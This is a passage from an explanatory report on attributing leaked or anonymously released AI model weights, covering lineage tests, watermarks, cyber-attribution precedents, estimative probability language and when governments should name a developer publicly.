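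Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, settled the matter in a post that TechBriefly (2024) dates to 31 January. He wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old model. Mistral had retrained Llama 2 as soon as it had access to its full computing cluster, because it wanted something to offer its first customers quickly. Mensch proposed an edit to the model's Hugging Face page with the comment "Might consider attribution", but did not ask Hugging Face to take the files down. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, the company seemed to have no plans to remove the model.

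Miqu's weights therefore derive from Meta's, Mistral did the last substantial training, and a customer's employee published the file. An investigator who asked only "whose model is this?" could have given at least two defensible answers.

A year later, Zhu and colleagues tested the descent from Llama 2. They compared the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 with three other models of the same design:

| Model compared with Llama 2 70B | Developer | p-value |
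|---|---|---|
| Miqu | Mistral | about 10⁻³⁰⁸ or less |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Meta | 0.571 |
| Palmyra-Fin-70B-32K | Writer | 0.539 |

The test linked Llama 2 to a French company's model but not to Meta's own later model. It detected the link even though the leaker had released only quantised (rounded) weights.

Suppose Mensch had said nothing, and an investigator had only this table without the developer column. The investigator would know that Miqu either came from Llama 2 or shared an ancestor with it. The obvious suspect would be Meta, which did not train Miqu. Anybody with a copy of Llama 2 and enough chips could have trained it, and the p-value is not evidence for Mistral over any of the others.

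The case for Mistral depends mainly on Mensch's word. Mensch was in a position to know, and volunteered the slightly awkward fact that a company famous for its own models had started from a competitor's. Zhu and colleagues' result shows that this part was true, but it supports the rest of Mensch's account less than it may seem to, because anyone could have compared Miqu with Llama 2 in January 2024 and then claimed to have trained Miqu.

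Mistral could have offered better proof by producing the original weights from before the rounding, which no impostor would have. Mensch also mentioned that the leaked copy had a watermark, a hidden mark that lets a developer recognise its own model, but the post did not explain how it worked. Zhu and colleagues describe a related method in which a developer fine-tunes a model on a secret string of random text and can later test any suspected copy by typing the beginning of the string. If Mistral gave each customer a differently marked copy, it could also have found out which customer the leak came from. Such marks work well for a developer that wants to claim a model. They would not help the agency with Delmar, which had no reason to mark Larch and would not reveal the secret if it had.

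Two weak clues, a nickname and a request format, led people to the right company behind Miqu within a day or so. A comparison with Llama 2 could not have identified the company. Yet within a month, a similar clue had led a major newspaper to the wrong conclusion about Yi-34B. Two cases are too few to estimate an error rate, and people are probably more likely to remember guesses that were later confirmed.

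### Planted clues

Nicknames and formats are also easy to fake. In cyber security, the standard warning about this is Olympic Destroyer, malware that knocked out the website of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, in February 2018. Analysts soon found resemblances to the work of several groups. Besides the password-stealing code, Cisco Talos described a file name and a file-erasing method that resembled those of Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea. Another company found a function for generating encryption keys that, to its knowledge, only a group called APT10 had used.

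Kaspersky found evidence that looked much better. Microsoft's programming tools insert a hidden record, called a Rich header, in most programs that lists the tools used to make them. The header in the part of Olympic Destroyer that erased files was identical to one in a known Lazarus program and, according to SecurityWeek, matched no other file in Kaspersky's database.

Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* recounts that the company's researchers nevertheless had doubts, because the motive and some of what they found on site in South Korea did not fit Lazarus. They therefore checked the header against the program. If the header was genuine, the attackers had used Visual Studio 6, an old version of Microsoft's tools. But the program referred to a Microsoft component that did not exist when that version came out, and other details showed that the attackers, who had copied the header from Lazarus,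 had used the 2010 version.

Kaspersky also found another copy of the malware with an apparently genuine header. Its timestamp was less than two hours after the attack on hotels in Pyeongchang, and Kaspersky suspects that the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to disguise the header. Kaspersky did not name a culprit, but it noted that the attackers had used a privacy service and a hosting company it had previously connected with Sofacy, the Russian-speaking group also known as APT28. *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, a case summary from the NATO-accredited research centre CCDCOE, lists an October 2020 statement in which the British government publicly blamed Russia for cyber-attacks on the Games.

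The forgery failed because the header was only a label. The attackers could change it without changing the program, so the header and the program could be inconsistent. Larch also has many labels, including the account name, the instructions and the component names, and the engineer could have changed all of them in an afternoon. Fine-tuning Larch to call itself another company's model, or to copy that model's tone, would take more work than changing a label but very little compared with the original training.

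Inherited weights are harder to fake because the model needs them to work. But a developer may be able to mislead investigators without faking anything, by starting from Alibaba's Qwen weights, which are free to download, and training them further. A lineage test would correctly show that the result descends from a Chinese model, and careless readers would conclude that a Chinese company had made it. To do the same with an unreleased model, the developer would first have to steal its weights.

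Another weakness of the simplest lineage test is that it relies on the order of a model's units. In principle, somebody could rearrange an unrelated model so that its units lined up with another's. The p-value is guaranteed to be valid only if nobody has arranged one model by looking at the other. Zhu and colleagues' more robust test should resist this trick, because its result does not depend on the order of the units. An investigator who fears a frame-up should run both tests.

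Running both tests could also expose an attempt to hide Larch's origin. If Larch had the same design as Ostby's model and only the robust test found a match, somebody had probably shuffled the units on purpose. Rid and Buchanan observe that how attackers cover their tracks can reveal their intentions and skill. Shuffled units would suggest that whoever handled the file knew about lineage tests and did not want Larch to match. That would make an accidental or careless leak less likely.

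### A blind trial

Part of this dispute is about whether laboratories' own training habits leave anything recognisable in the weights, which nobody has established. If they do, engineers might one day tell Delmar's work from that of another company that started with the same base model. Zhu and colleagues' tests cannot settle this, because they measure whether models are related. Anyone could also have looked up how the models in their main experiment were related.

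A blind trial on checkpoints of known origin would be more convincing. An organiser could ask ten laboratories to fine-tune the same base model four times each, using different data every time. Analysts would receive the 40 checkpoints without names, along with labelled examples of each laboratory's earlier work, and try to match each checkpoint to a laboratory. If they guessed, they would get about four right. They would get ten or more right by luck only about once in 200 trials, so a score of ten would be good evidence that the weights contain some trace of who trained them. But three out of four answers would still be wrong, which is far too many to support an accusation.

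A second team could work without the weights, using the sort of material that surrounds a real leak, such as the uploader's account, the accompanying files and a sample of data-centre records. A third team would get everything, including the weights. If the third team did no better than the second, expert investigators would gain little from studying the weights once they knew the model's lineage.

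The organiser should also include some models that descend from nothing in the analysts' collection and a few with planted clues. Without these, the trial would reward analysts who always name somebody. Analysts have to be allowed to answer "don't know". The organiser should also score lineage and developer separately, because good results on the easier question could hide poor results on the other.

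Such a trial would make the analysts look somewhat better than they are. The laboratories that volunteered would probably have the least to hide, and a real investigator seldom starts with a list of ten suspects that is certain to include the right one. Poor results would therefore be more informative than good ones. If analysts could not name the developer even under these conditions, the agency should stop asking its engineers who trained Larch and spend the money on finding out who rented the chips. If they did well, and Delmar had published other models, the engineers might be able to identify Delmar as a suspect before the agency had seen any invoices. The agency could then ask the court for Delmar's checkpoints.

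## How should certainty be stated?

Suppose the agency thinks that Delmar trained Larch but cannot prove it, and the minister asks how sure it is. An intelligence analyst would answer with a word from an agreed list, such as "likely", while a statistician would rather give a number from a test. The agency has evidence suited to both kinds of answer, so it has to decide when to use each.

### What "serious possibility" meant

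In March 1951, American intelligence agencies jointly estimated that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped produce the estimate, recalls in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that a senior State Department official asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent told him he had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his staff had understood something much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues on his board who had agreed to the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

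This was only an informal poll about one phrase. But the people who disagreed had worked on the text together, so careless reading can't explain the result. They had apparently agreed only because each could read the phrase in his own way.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table that matched words to odds. They began with 11 phrases but settled on five, because their evidence could not support such fine distinctions and readers would not have noticed them. They also wanted to reserve "possible" for things nobody could put odds on, and to ban modifiers such as "serious".

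Some colleagues liked the table and others laughed at it. Kent's most determined opponents, whom he called "poets", thought fixed definitions gave language a false precision and many readers would miss the intended meaning anyway. Kent admitted they were probably right about the readers. He gave up on an agreed vocabulary and settled for persuading people one at a time.

American agencies now have the vocabulary that Kent could not get. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called Intelligence Community Directive 203, has seven bands of probability. Britain also uses seven, set out in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). According to the government, its Defence Intelligence organisation developed the original British scale in the early 2000s.

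| Kent | ODNI | UK government |
|---|---|---|
| – | Almost no chance, 1–5% | Remote chance, above 0 to about 5% |
| Almost certainly not, 2–12% | Very unlikely, 5–20% | Highly unlikely, about 10–20% |
| Probably not, 20–40% | Unlikely, 20–45% | Unlikely, about 25–35% |
| – | – | Realistic possibility, about 40% to just under 50% |
| Chances about even, 40–60% | Roughly even chance, 45–55% | – |
| Probable, 63–87% | Likely, 55–80% | Likely, about 55–75% |
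| – | Very likely, 80–95% | Highly likely, about 80–90% |
| Almost certain, 87–99% | Almost certain, 95–99% | Almost certain, about 95% to just under 100% |

The American bands touch, so an analyst who puts the probability at exactly 80% can choose between "likely" and "very likely". The British bands have gaps, which discourages arguments about which term is nearer to 77%. British analysts have no term for an even chance, so two allied agencies that both put the probability at 50% would struggle to issue a joint statement.

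The UK government prefers words to figures because most intelligence judgements do not come from quantitative data, and readers might take "55%" too literally. It says it drew on academic research to choose terms and ranges that match an average reader's understanding as closely as possible. But a scale works much better when the reader can see it, and a minister's press statement will probably leave it out.

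### Probability and confidence

Both countries also rate analytic confidence, which describes how good the evidence and reasoning are. Suppose one analyst has tossed a coin 10,000 times and got heads about half the time. Another has never seen the coin and has no reason to favour either side. Both put the chance of heads at 50%, but the first estimate deserves high confidence. The second deserves very little, and new evidence could easily change it.

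Under the American directive, analysts must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. "We assess with high confidence that Delmar likely trained Larch" breaks this rule. A hurried reader could easily remember only "high confidence" and conclude that the agency was nearly certain, even though "likely" can mean a probability as low as 55%.

ODNI does not define high, moderate or low confidence in the directive, and private companies have written their own definitions. The security company Sophos adapts an older ODNI scale for its own attributions in *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language*. High confidence requires consistent reporting from several sources, few gaps, few assumptions and little chance of deception. Sophos warns that a judgement can meet all these conditions and still be wrong. On this definition, CrowdStrike's "high confidence" that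 Putter Panda belonged to Unit 61486 was a rating of the evidence, and readers had to guess the probability that the attribution was correct.

The British system gives analysts more help. They rate their confidence in a judgement after considering the information behind it, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex or changeable the subject is. They then state where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, how to reduce it. This statement is probably more useful than a rating of "moderate confidence", because a minister who reads "we have not seen Delmar's checkpoints" knows what to ask a court for.

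Some American intelligence officers doubt that confidence levels are worth keeping. The US government's National Intelligence University (NIU) reviewed the history of these levels in a 2019 paper. The October 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons of mass destruction, which was badly wrong, used confidence levels without explaining them. Congress then required agencies to express uncertainty properly, and ODNI issued the first version of Directive 203 in 2007. Some agencies still based the levels only on the quality of the sources, while others also counted assumptions, the difficulty of the question and the risk of deception. Senior readers complained of confusion, which led to a 2013 instruction to separate statements of confidence from statements of likelihood. NIU reports that the confusion continued even after ODNI added this rule to the directive, and that most products seemed to default to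 "moderate".

NIU also points out that probability and confidence are not fully separable. An analyst can plausibly write that one country will probably invade another and express moderate confidence in that judgement. But it makes no sense to say with low confidence that the country will almost certainly invade, because poor evidence cannot justify near certainty. The agency should therefore be suspicious of any finding on Delmar that combines an extreme probability with low confidence.

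### What a p-value measures

The agency's strongest result on Larch is a p-value of about 10⁻³⁰⁸ from a test of whether it shares weights with Ostby's base model. A p-value is neither the probability that a judgement is true nor a rating of the evidence, so it can't be translated as "almost certain" or "high confidence".

A p-value calculation assumes that the models are independent, but the minister wants to know how probable that is. The answer depends partly on how common related pairs are among those compared. Suppose the agency compares 1,000 pairs of models, of which 10 are related, and counts a p-value of 0.01 or less as a match. Even if the test finds all 10 related pairs, it will also match about 10 of the 990 unrelated ones by chance. Only about half of the matches will be real, although each has a p-value of 0.01 or less.

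With a p-value of 10⁻³⁰⁸, the agency need not worry about a chance match, but its attribution could still be wrong. Somebody may have given the agency the wrong file, the software may have a bug, or Ostby may have trained its model in a way that breaks the test's assumptions. The p-value doesn't reflect any of these possibilities, so the confidence rating should cover them. To address them, the agency needs to check its files and have another laboratory repeat the work.

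Even a perfect lineage result does not identify the developer. Zhu and colleagues' match of Miqu to Llama 2, for example, did not show who had trained Miqu. Statisticians measure how well evidence separates two explanations by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under the other. If 20 organisations could have trained Larch from Ostby's weights, the test would give the same match whichever of them did it. The ratio between any two is therefore 1, and the result does not favour Delmar over any of the others.

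### Twenty suspects

To see how the agency could get from 20 names to one, suppose that it regards all 20 as equally suspect. Delmar then starts with a probability of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. The agency updates the odds by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of each new clue:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A chip supplier's records show that Delmar rented enough chips during the right four months. The agency judges a rental like this 10 times more likely if Delmar trained Larch than if it did not. The odds become 10 to 19, a probability of 10/(10 + 19), or about 34%. The records are a useful lead, but on the American scale it is still "unlikely" that Delmar trained Larch.

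An informant then reports that Delmar had been training a large model in secret. The agency judges such a report 8 times more likely if Delmar is responsible than if it is not. If the informant and the supplier are independent, the odds become 80 to 19 and the probability is about 81%, which is "very likely".

Both ratios are invented, and nobody has measured anything like them for anonymous models. The table shows how much the answer depends on them and on the agency's other assumptions.

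| Assumption | Probability that Delmar trained Larch | American term |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's records are the only clue | 34% | Unlikely |
| The records and the informant are independent | 81% | Very likely |
| The informant was only repeating what the supplier had said | 34% | Unlikely |
| Both clues are independent but half as strong (ratios of 5 and 4) | 51% | Roughly even chance |
| The agency overlooked a developer that the clues do not fit | 80% | Likely or very likely |
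| The agency overlooked a developer that the clues fit as well as they fit Delmar | 45% | Unlikely |

The most likely mistake is probably counting the same information twice. An informant who heard about the chips from the supplier adds nothing to the supplier's account, but the agency could receive the informant's report through another country's intelligence service and mistake it for separate confirmation. To catch the mistake, the agency would need to know how the informant learned about the chips, and the other service may refuse to say.

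Leaving an organisation off the list can cause as large an error. Adding a 21st organisation that the clues don't fit hardly changes the result. But adding one that also rented the chips and fits the informant's description equally well lowers Delmar's probability from 81% to just under 45%. The formula always divides 100% among the names on the list, so it cannot show that one is missing. The agency will get the same 81% for Delmar even if the real developer is not on the list.

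Researchers can measure some ratios. *One Token Is Enough* tested 165 genuine and 27,060 false claims about which model an online service was running. At the threshold where both kinds of error were equally common, genuine claims passed 92.7% of the time and false ones 7.3%, a ratio of about 13. A very close match is stronger evidence than a bare pass. The distance between Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, and one of Alibaba's Qwen models was 0.141, almost the same as the median distance of 0.140 between two samples of the same model.

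A measured ratio can mislead when the agency applies it to a different kind of case from those it was measured on. NVIDIA documents that it built a Nemotron model from Llama 3.3, but the model's answers were closer to Qwen's than to any Llama model's, apparently because NVIDIA had trained it so heavily afterwards. An agency that applied the ratio of 13 to heavily retrained models would be far too confident. The ratio also concerns only the model's identity, and there is no similar collection of genuine and false cases that would let the agency measure a ratio for evidence from chip rentals or informants.

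### The argument over 0.927

The dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro model shows what happens when people publish a number without agreeing on what it means. On 30 June 2025, Huawei released the weights of Pangu, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts, called experts, for each token. Four days later, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), writing as the Honest AGI Community, posted *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*. They argued that Huawei had built Pangu by "upcycling" Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, or converting it from an ordinary model into a mixture of experts and training it further.

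Each layer of a language model has four tables of weights that control attention, the process by which the model relates tokens to one another. Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the weights in each table. They plotted how it changed from the first layer to the last, rescaled the curves and measured the correlation between the two models' curves. The four correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, with an average of 0.927.

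Yoon and colleagues got the usual scores of 0.3 to 0.7 from a dozen models they measured for comparison, among which even close relatives rarely exceeded 0.8. They also showed that the curves persisted in models with known parents. The most relevant was Qwen1.5-MoE, which Alibaba had made by upcycling a smaller model, as Huawei had allegedly done. This is real evidence that Pangu and Qwen share weights. However, 12 models make only 66 pairs, and many of those are related. Yoon and colleagues gave no rate of false matches, and they called the chance of similar patterns arising independently "extremely low" without calculating it.

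They did calculate p-values for correlations, but the usual p-value for a correlation tests whether two curves are unrelated. That is a poor test of whether two models are unrelated, because the curves of separately trained models tend to look somewhat alike. With 48 layers, a correlation of 0.5 would have a p-value of about 0.0003, even though 0.5 is an ordinary score for an unrelated pair.

On 5 July, Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab said that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model After Allegations of Copying Alibaba's* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports that the accusers had also found an Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's published code. Huawei replied that it followed open-source licences and marked other people's code as they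 required, which is a reasonable answer about the code. The notice shows that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's software, as developers often do, but it is only weak evidence that the model's weights were copied.

The main technical objection was that standard deviations are too crude to show that one model comes from another. Critics wanted to know how high unrelated models could score. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) partly answered this in *Who Built This Model?* by testing the method on a larger collection of models. Scores for independently trained models overlapped substantially with scores for different-sized models from the same series, including at around 0.92. They rescaled their scores to run from 0 to 1, so their 0.92 may not correspond exactly to a correlation of 0.92. They also found that the method gives high scores to models that share a base, which is the relationship alleged here.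 Their results weaken the claim that a score like Pangu's is extraordinary, but they do not show that the accusation is false.

Readers could also agree about the statistic, make no arithmetic mistakes, and still reach different conclusions because they started with different beliefs. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 90% of derived models score at least 0.927 against their parent, and that 3% of unrelated pairs do. The likelihood ratio is then 30. A reader who thought Huawei was as likely as not to have used Qwen would move from 50% to about 97%. A reader who trusted Huawei's account and started at 5% would move to about 61%.

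The dispute seems never to have been resolved. The accusers' analysis was deleted from GitHub, although The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* notes that an archived copy survives. Alibaba had not commented by 7 July 2025. A year later, Bin Adil and Aamir complained that no neutral party had been able to repeat the analysis, but they did not report a result for Pangu themselves. Since Huawei had published Pangu's weights, Zhu and colleagues' test for models of different designs might well settle whether the two models share any weights.

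Yoon and colleagues also went well beyond the question of descent by alleging possible fabrication in Huawei's technical report and writing that core contributors were "probably aware of their misconduct". They had measured weights, and even a perfect lineage test could not show what anybody at Huawei knew. They gave no separate evidence for their judgement about people's honesty.

### Whether to calculate at all

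Rid and Buchanan would probably think the Pangu dispute supports their distrust of formal precision. A figure with three decimal places looked like a finding, and people then had to argue about what it meant. In the Q Model, analysts reduce the details to the essentials and present the result in estimative language. A precise technical result should not make the whole attribution sound precise.

The worked example partly supports them. The 81% for Delmar depends on two ratios that somebody at the agency made up. Halving both lowers the probability from "very likely" to an even chance, and no experiment could show which pair of ratios is right. If the minister announced "81%", most people would assume somebody had measured it.

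The testers' best reply is that other people can check a number. Bin Adil and Aamir publish the data behind their results, so anyone who doubts a score can recalculate it. If their tool cannot make one of its measurements, it substitutes the average for unrelated models, so that missing evidence doesn't count as a sign of descent. When they tried it on real models, the lowest score for a true link was 0.94 and the highest for a false one was 0.66. But they advise readers to trust the ranking of candidates more than the exact probabilities, which is close to what Rid and Buchanan would advise.

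Their choice of words is less successful. They always describe a match as "statistically consistent with derivation from" another model, to avoid making an accusation. Kent would probably have disliked the phrase, because it gives no odds. Larch is consistent with training by any of the 20 organisations, although 19 of them had nothing to do with it. A reader could take "consistent with" to mean anything from "we cannot rule it out" to "we are sure".

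Each side is right about part of the problem. The agency should publish the result of its lineage test, because outsiders can repeat the test. For the developer, it should give the minister a term with a defined probability range, because the evidence will not support a more precise estimate. It should still calculate the probability privately, because analysts then have to state how strong they think each clue is and whether two clues are independent. Without the calculation, analysts who felt that Delmar was "very likely" responsible might never ask where the informant got the story.

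A defined word also lets the agency check its own record, which it can't do with undefined phrases such as "consistent with" or "serious possibility". If the agency uses "very likely" for 40 judgements and later learns the truth about all of them, between 32 and 38 should be correct.

### A sample finding

Kent's essay opens with an officer who is describing an aerial photograph. The officer states as a fact that there is an airfield, judges that it is "almost certainly" military, and guesses that its owners will probably extend the runway. Larch calls for similar distinctions. The shared weights are as close to a fact as the agency will get, while Delmar's role is a judgement. The agency could report:

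> Larch shares weights with Ostby's published base model and almost certainly descends from it. We have high confidence in this judgement. Two different tests agree, and laboratories in two other countries repeated both. The results would be the same whichever organisation had trained Larch. Delmar very likely carried out the last substantial training. We have moderate confidence in this judgement. A supplier's records show that Delmar rented enough chips at the right time, and an informant reported that Delmar was secretly training a large model. We assume that the informant did not learn this from the supplier, and that we have not overlooked another developer that fits the evidence. If either assumption is wrong, we may have to change "very likely" to "unlikely". Comparing Larch with Delmar's own checkpoints would probably settle whether Delmar carried out this training. We have reached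 no judgement on who published Larch or who paid for it.

The agency wrote "almost certainly descends" because the tests cannot rule out that both models descend from an earlier Ostby model. It left out the figure of 10⁻³⁰⁸, which belongs in a technical annex, because a minister who saw it on the first page might take it as a measure of how strong the case against Delmar is.

"Moderate" is a generous rating for two sources that might be one, and a cautious analyst could argue for "low". With a "low" rating, "very likely" would be hard to defend, for the reason NIU gives, so the agency should probably lower the probability too. The American directive also requires analysts to explain how a new judgement differs from one they have already published. If the informant later admits to hearing everything from the supplier, the agency would have to tell the minister that the case against Delmar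 had fallen from 81% to 34%, even if the minister had already named Delmar in public.

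## When should a developer be named in public?

The agency has told the minister that Delmar very likely trained Larch, and the minister wants to announce it at a press conference. Deciding whether to make an accusation is separate from working out who is responsible. A government can be fairly sure who is responsible and still not accuse anyone formally. The United States, for example, never formally accused China of stealing the OPM personnel records.

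Egloff and Smeets (2021), in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, offer governments a framework for deciding when to name an attacker in public. A government that has identified an intruder can tell the public, tell the accused state in private, or keep the finding to itself and perhaps a few partners. Egloff and Smeets recommend that, before an intrusion happens, governments think about what they want public accusations to achieve, so that the attacker doesn't push them into a hasty response. They also argue that more accusations are not always better.

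### What an accusation can achieve

Egloff and Smeets list six aims. A government may want to set norms by showing which behaviour it considers unacceptable. It may want to deter or stop an attacker, although most scholars doubt that this works. It may want to cause friction by forcing the attacker to spend time replacing exposed tools. It may want to warn potential victims. Anne Neuberger, then head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, said that network administrators fix a flaw sooner when they hear that a foreign intelligence service is using it. It may want to bring allies together by acting jointly. Finally, an agency that publicises a successful investigation may find it easier to defend its budget.

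Four groups of factors then favour or constrain going public. Egloff and Smeets wrote only about states and intrusions, so the last column of the table is an inference.

| Factors | Questions about an intrusion | A similar question about Larch |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | How certain is the finding, and which sources would publication expose? | Could Delmar work out who the informant is? |
| Severity | What did the attacker intend, and how much harm did the attack do? | What can people do with Larch that they couldn't do with earlier free models? |
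| Geopolitics | How good are relations with the accused state, and is this the right moment? | Where is Delmar based, and is its government negotiating about AI? |
| Handling and follow-up | What can the government do next, and will allies join in? | Has Delmar broken a law that somebody can enforce? |

The framework has no weights or scores, and Egloff and Smeets don't expect anyone to devise a reliable scoring system. Two governments could therefore work through the same questions and make opposite decisions. The framework is still useful as a check on a minister who is thinking about only one of the questions.

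Their main example is a Dutch case from 2018. On 13 April, Dutch counter-intelligence officers caught four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, in a car near the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The car contained equipment for breaking into the organisation's network. The Dutch government said nothing in public until 4 October, when it showed copies of the men's passports, photographs of the equipment and a receipt for a taxi from a GRU barracks to the airport in Moscow. It had spent part of those six months persuading other governments to join it in accusing Russia. Within about a day, 17 other states, the EU and NATO had backed the Dutch, British and American accusations.

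The Dutch could publish so much because they had caught the men in person. If the evidence had come from spying on the GRU's computers, they would have lost a valuable source by publishing it. Egloff and Smeets doubt that this was a good case for setting norms, since Western states also spy on international organisations. They think it made more sense as a way to push back against the GRU after a former Russian officer was poisoned in Salisbury, England.

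### 164 accusations and very few probabilities

Rupp and Paulus (2023), in *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, compared 164 official accusations by four governments. The United States had made 109, Germany 32, Australia 17 and Japan 6. Rupp and Paulus compared them on 13 parameters:

- the channel, such as a ministerial statement or an indictment, and the part of government that used it
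- the description of the operation, its severity and the culprit
- any message to the culprit, any evidence, and any statement of probability or confidence
- cooperation with other countries
- the government's aims, and any reference to its own policy, earlier accusations or international norms.

All the accusations described the operation and identified a culprit, though some named individual officers and others gave only a hacking group's nickname. Many gave no evidence. Germany once referred only to "reliable findings", and Australia cited advice from its intelligence agencies in a third of its public statements. The United States, Germany and Japan stated a probability or confidence level in a few cases. Australia never did, although its former cyber ambassador hinted that the government aimed for proof "beyond a reasonable doubt".

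The careful wording analysts use in private therefore seldom reaches the public. If the minister followed the usual practice, "Delmar very likely trained Larch" would become "Delmar trained Larch".

Rupp and Paulus found that governments mentioned evidence slightly more often over time, and that the United States had begun to publish technical advisories alongside some of its political statements and indictments. But they studied only four countries, all Western or allied with the West.

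Other counts are hard to compare with Rupp and Paulus's. They note that in August 2023 the European Repository of Cyber Incidents, a public database, listed 259 incidents that the affected government had attributed. The Congressional Research Service's 2025 list is newer than their count but has only 44 campaigns attributed by the United States, compared with their 109 announcements. The main reason is presumably that one campaign can lead to several announcements.

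### A hint and an indictment

Rid and Buchanan compare two American disclosures that differ greatly in how much detail they give. In *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack*, a speech he gave as defence secretary, Leon Panetta (2012) described Shamoon, malware that had made more than 30,000 computers useless in an attack on Saudi Aramco. More than a dozen paragraphs later, in a passage about recruiting cyber specialists, he mentioned that Iran had "undertaken a concerted effort to use cyberspace to its advantage". He also warned attackers that the United States could locate them.

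The international press widely reported Panetta's remarks as an accusation against Iran, but he had given no evidence and had never said that Iran attacked Aramco. A hint like this protects sources and lets the government deny that it accused anyone. It also leaves outsiders with no evidence to check and the suspect with no clear charge to answer.

American prosecutors were much more specific on 19 May 2014, when they announced the indictment of five officers of the Chinese army's Unit 61398. The indictment named the officers and six victims, and described what the officers had allegedly stolen and when. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*, these were the first criminal charges against known state actors for hacking. Carlin, in *Assistant Attorney General for National Security John Carlin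 Speaks at the Press Conference*, described the indictment as "backed by the independence and credibility of our criminal justice system".

That was only partly true. Prosecutors would have had to prove the charges at a trial, but China was never likely to hand over the officers. Rid and Buchanan also point out that the indictment contained few forensic details, fewer than Mandiant's report on the same unit 15 months earlier. The government could withhold them partly because Mandiant had already published so much. Rupp and Paulus observe that governments can cite companies' reports to support an accusation without revealing their own intelligence.

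Rid and Buchanan think officials tend to be too secretive, because publishing more detail makes an accusation more credible, helps outsiders improve the analysis and helps other potential victims defend themselves. Egloff and Smeets emphasize the drawbacks more. The accused learns what the accuser can see and may abandon the tools or servers that the accuser was watching. Sometimes the accuser gains instead, because an intruder hurrying to clean up may reveal more. Rupp and Paulus add that once a government publishes strong evidence, it may have to do so every time.

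In the Larch case, the lineage test is the safest evidence to publish, though it does not point to Delmar. The informant's report does, but perhaps only a handful of people knew about the secret training, so publishing the report could identify the informant. The supplier's records are probably the best compromise, if the supplier or a court allows the agency to show them.

### What happened after Mandiant's report

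In 2010 Mandiant wrote that there was no way to tell how far the Chinese government was involved in the intrusions it was investigating. Mandiant's *APT1* (2013) said that the company now had the evidence to change its view. China called the accusation "unprofessional and baseless", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mandiant*.

According to Rid and Buchanan, APT1's activity stopped for 41 days and stayed below normal until nearly 160 days after exposure. Columbia SIPA's *The Impact of Information Disclosures on APT Operations* (2020), a study by nine postgraduates, says the group returned after 33 days, on 25 March 2013, and reached normal levels after 153 days, on 22 July, although both cite the same follow-up report by Mandiant.

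The longer figures fit those dates if the count starts on 12 February, about a week before Mandiant published its report. That date fell during the Chinese New Year holidays, so some of the 41 days were probably time off. Even on the shorter count, APT1 needed about five months to get back to normal.

The group used that time to move to new servers and domains. The Diplomat's *China Expands Cyber Spying* (2014) reports that Mandiant itself concluded that exposure had not yet led to a diplomatic solution.

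Recognisable APT1 activity ended after the indictment in May 2014. Columbia SIPA's team believes the two disclosures contributed directly, but thinks China probably moved the group's people and tools to other units. The team mentions other possible causes, including a reorganisation of China's military cyber forces, a campaign against corruption and the 2015 agreement between the American and Chinese presidents on commercial espionage. The agreement came too late to explain the end of activity in 2014, but the other causes are hard to rule out.

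The team studied eight hacking groups in detail. Disclosures often disrupted them for a short time but generally did not stop them, and may have made some more resilient. The exceptions were two Chinese groups, APT1 and APT10. APT10's recognisable activity ended after an American indictment in December 2018. It is plausible that indictments work better than reports, because people under indictment risk arrest when they travel, but two cases are too few to show this.

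An investigator can also disrupt an operation without naming anyone. Rid and Buchanan describe two espionage operations, MiniDuke and Icefog, that disappeared after Kaspersky published reports on them, although Kaspersky had not identified even a suspected country. Preparing victims before publication can also help disrupt an operation. The accounting firm PwC gave victims time to plan how to regain control of their networks before it published a 2017 report on APT10. Columbia SIPA's team thinks this partly explains why the report disrupted the group for about seven weeks.

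### What the law asks of an accuser

International law requires little of a government that only makes an accusation. Rupp and Paulus report that several states see no legal duty to publish evidence. The United States took this position in 2021, but added that public attributions should, where feasible, include "sufficient evidence to allow corroboration or cross-checking of allegations". UN members have agreed that states "should consider all relevant information" about an incident, but that norm is voluntary and barely covers what to publish.

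The law is stricter about when a state is responsible for other people's actions. A state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, such as its army, and of private groups that act on its instructions or under its direction or control. A hacker's nationality or location is not enough to make a state responsible. An accuser that retaliates with measures that would normally be unlawful bears the legal risk of having blamed the wrong state.

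The minister would be accusing a company, so most of these rules would not apply unless the minister also claimed that a foreign government had directed Delmar. National law would matter more. Delmar could sue for defamation in many countries, and anyone charged with a crime would have a right to a fair trial. Egloff and Smeets warn that a public accusation can interfere with a trial by prejudging who committed the crime. They raise the same concern about sanctions that punish people before a court has found them guilty.

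American intelligence agencies already use some of the courts' language. Rupp and Paulus quote ODNI's 2018 guide, which defines high confidence as "beyond a reasonable doubt with no reasonable alternative". Moderate confidence requires "clear and convincing" evidence, and the evidence for any alternative must be only circumstantial. By that standard, even the agency's "moderate" rating of the case against Delmar may be too high.

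### Accusing a company over a model

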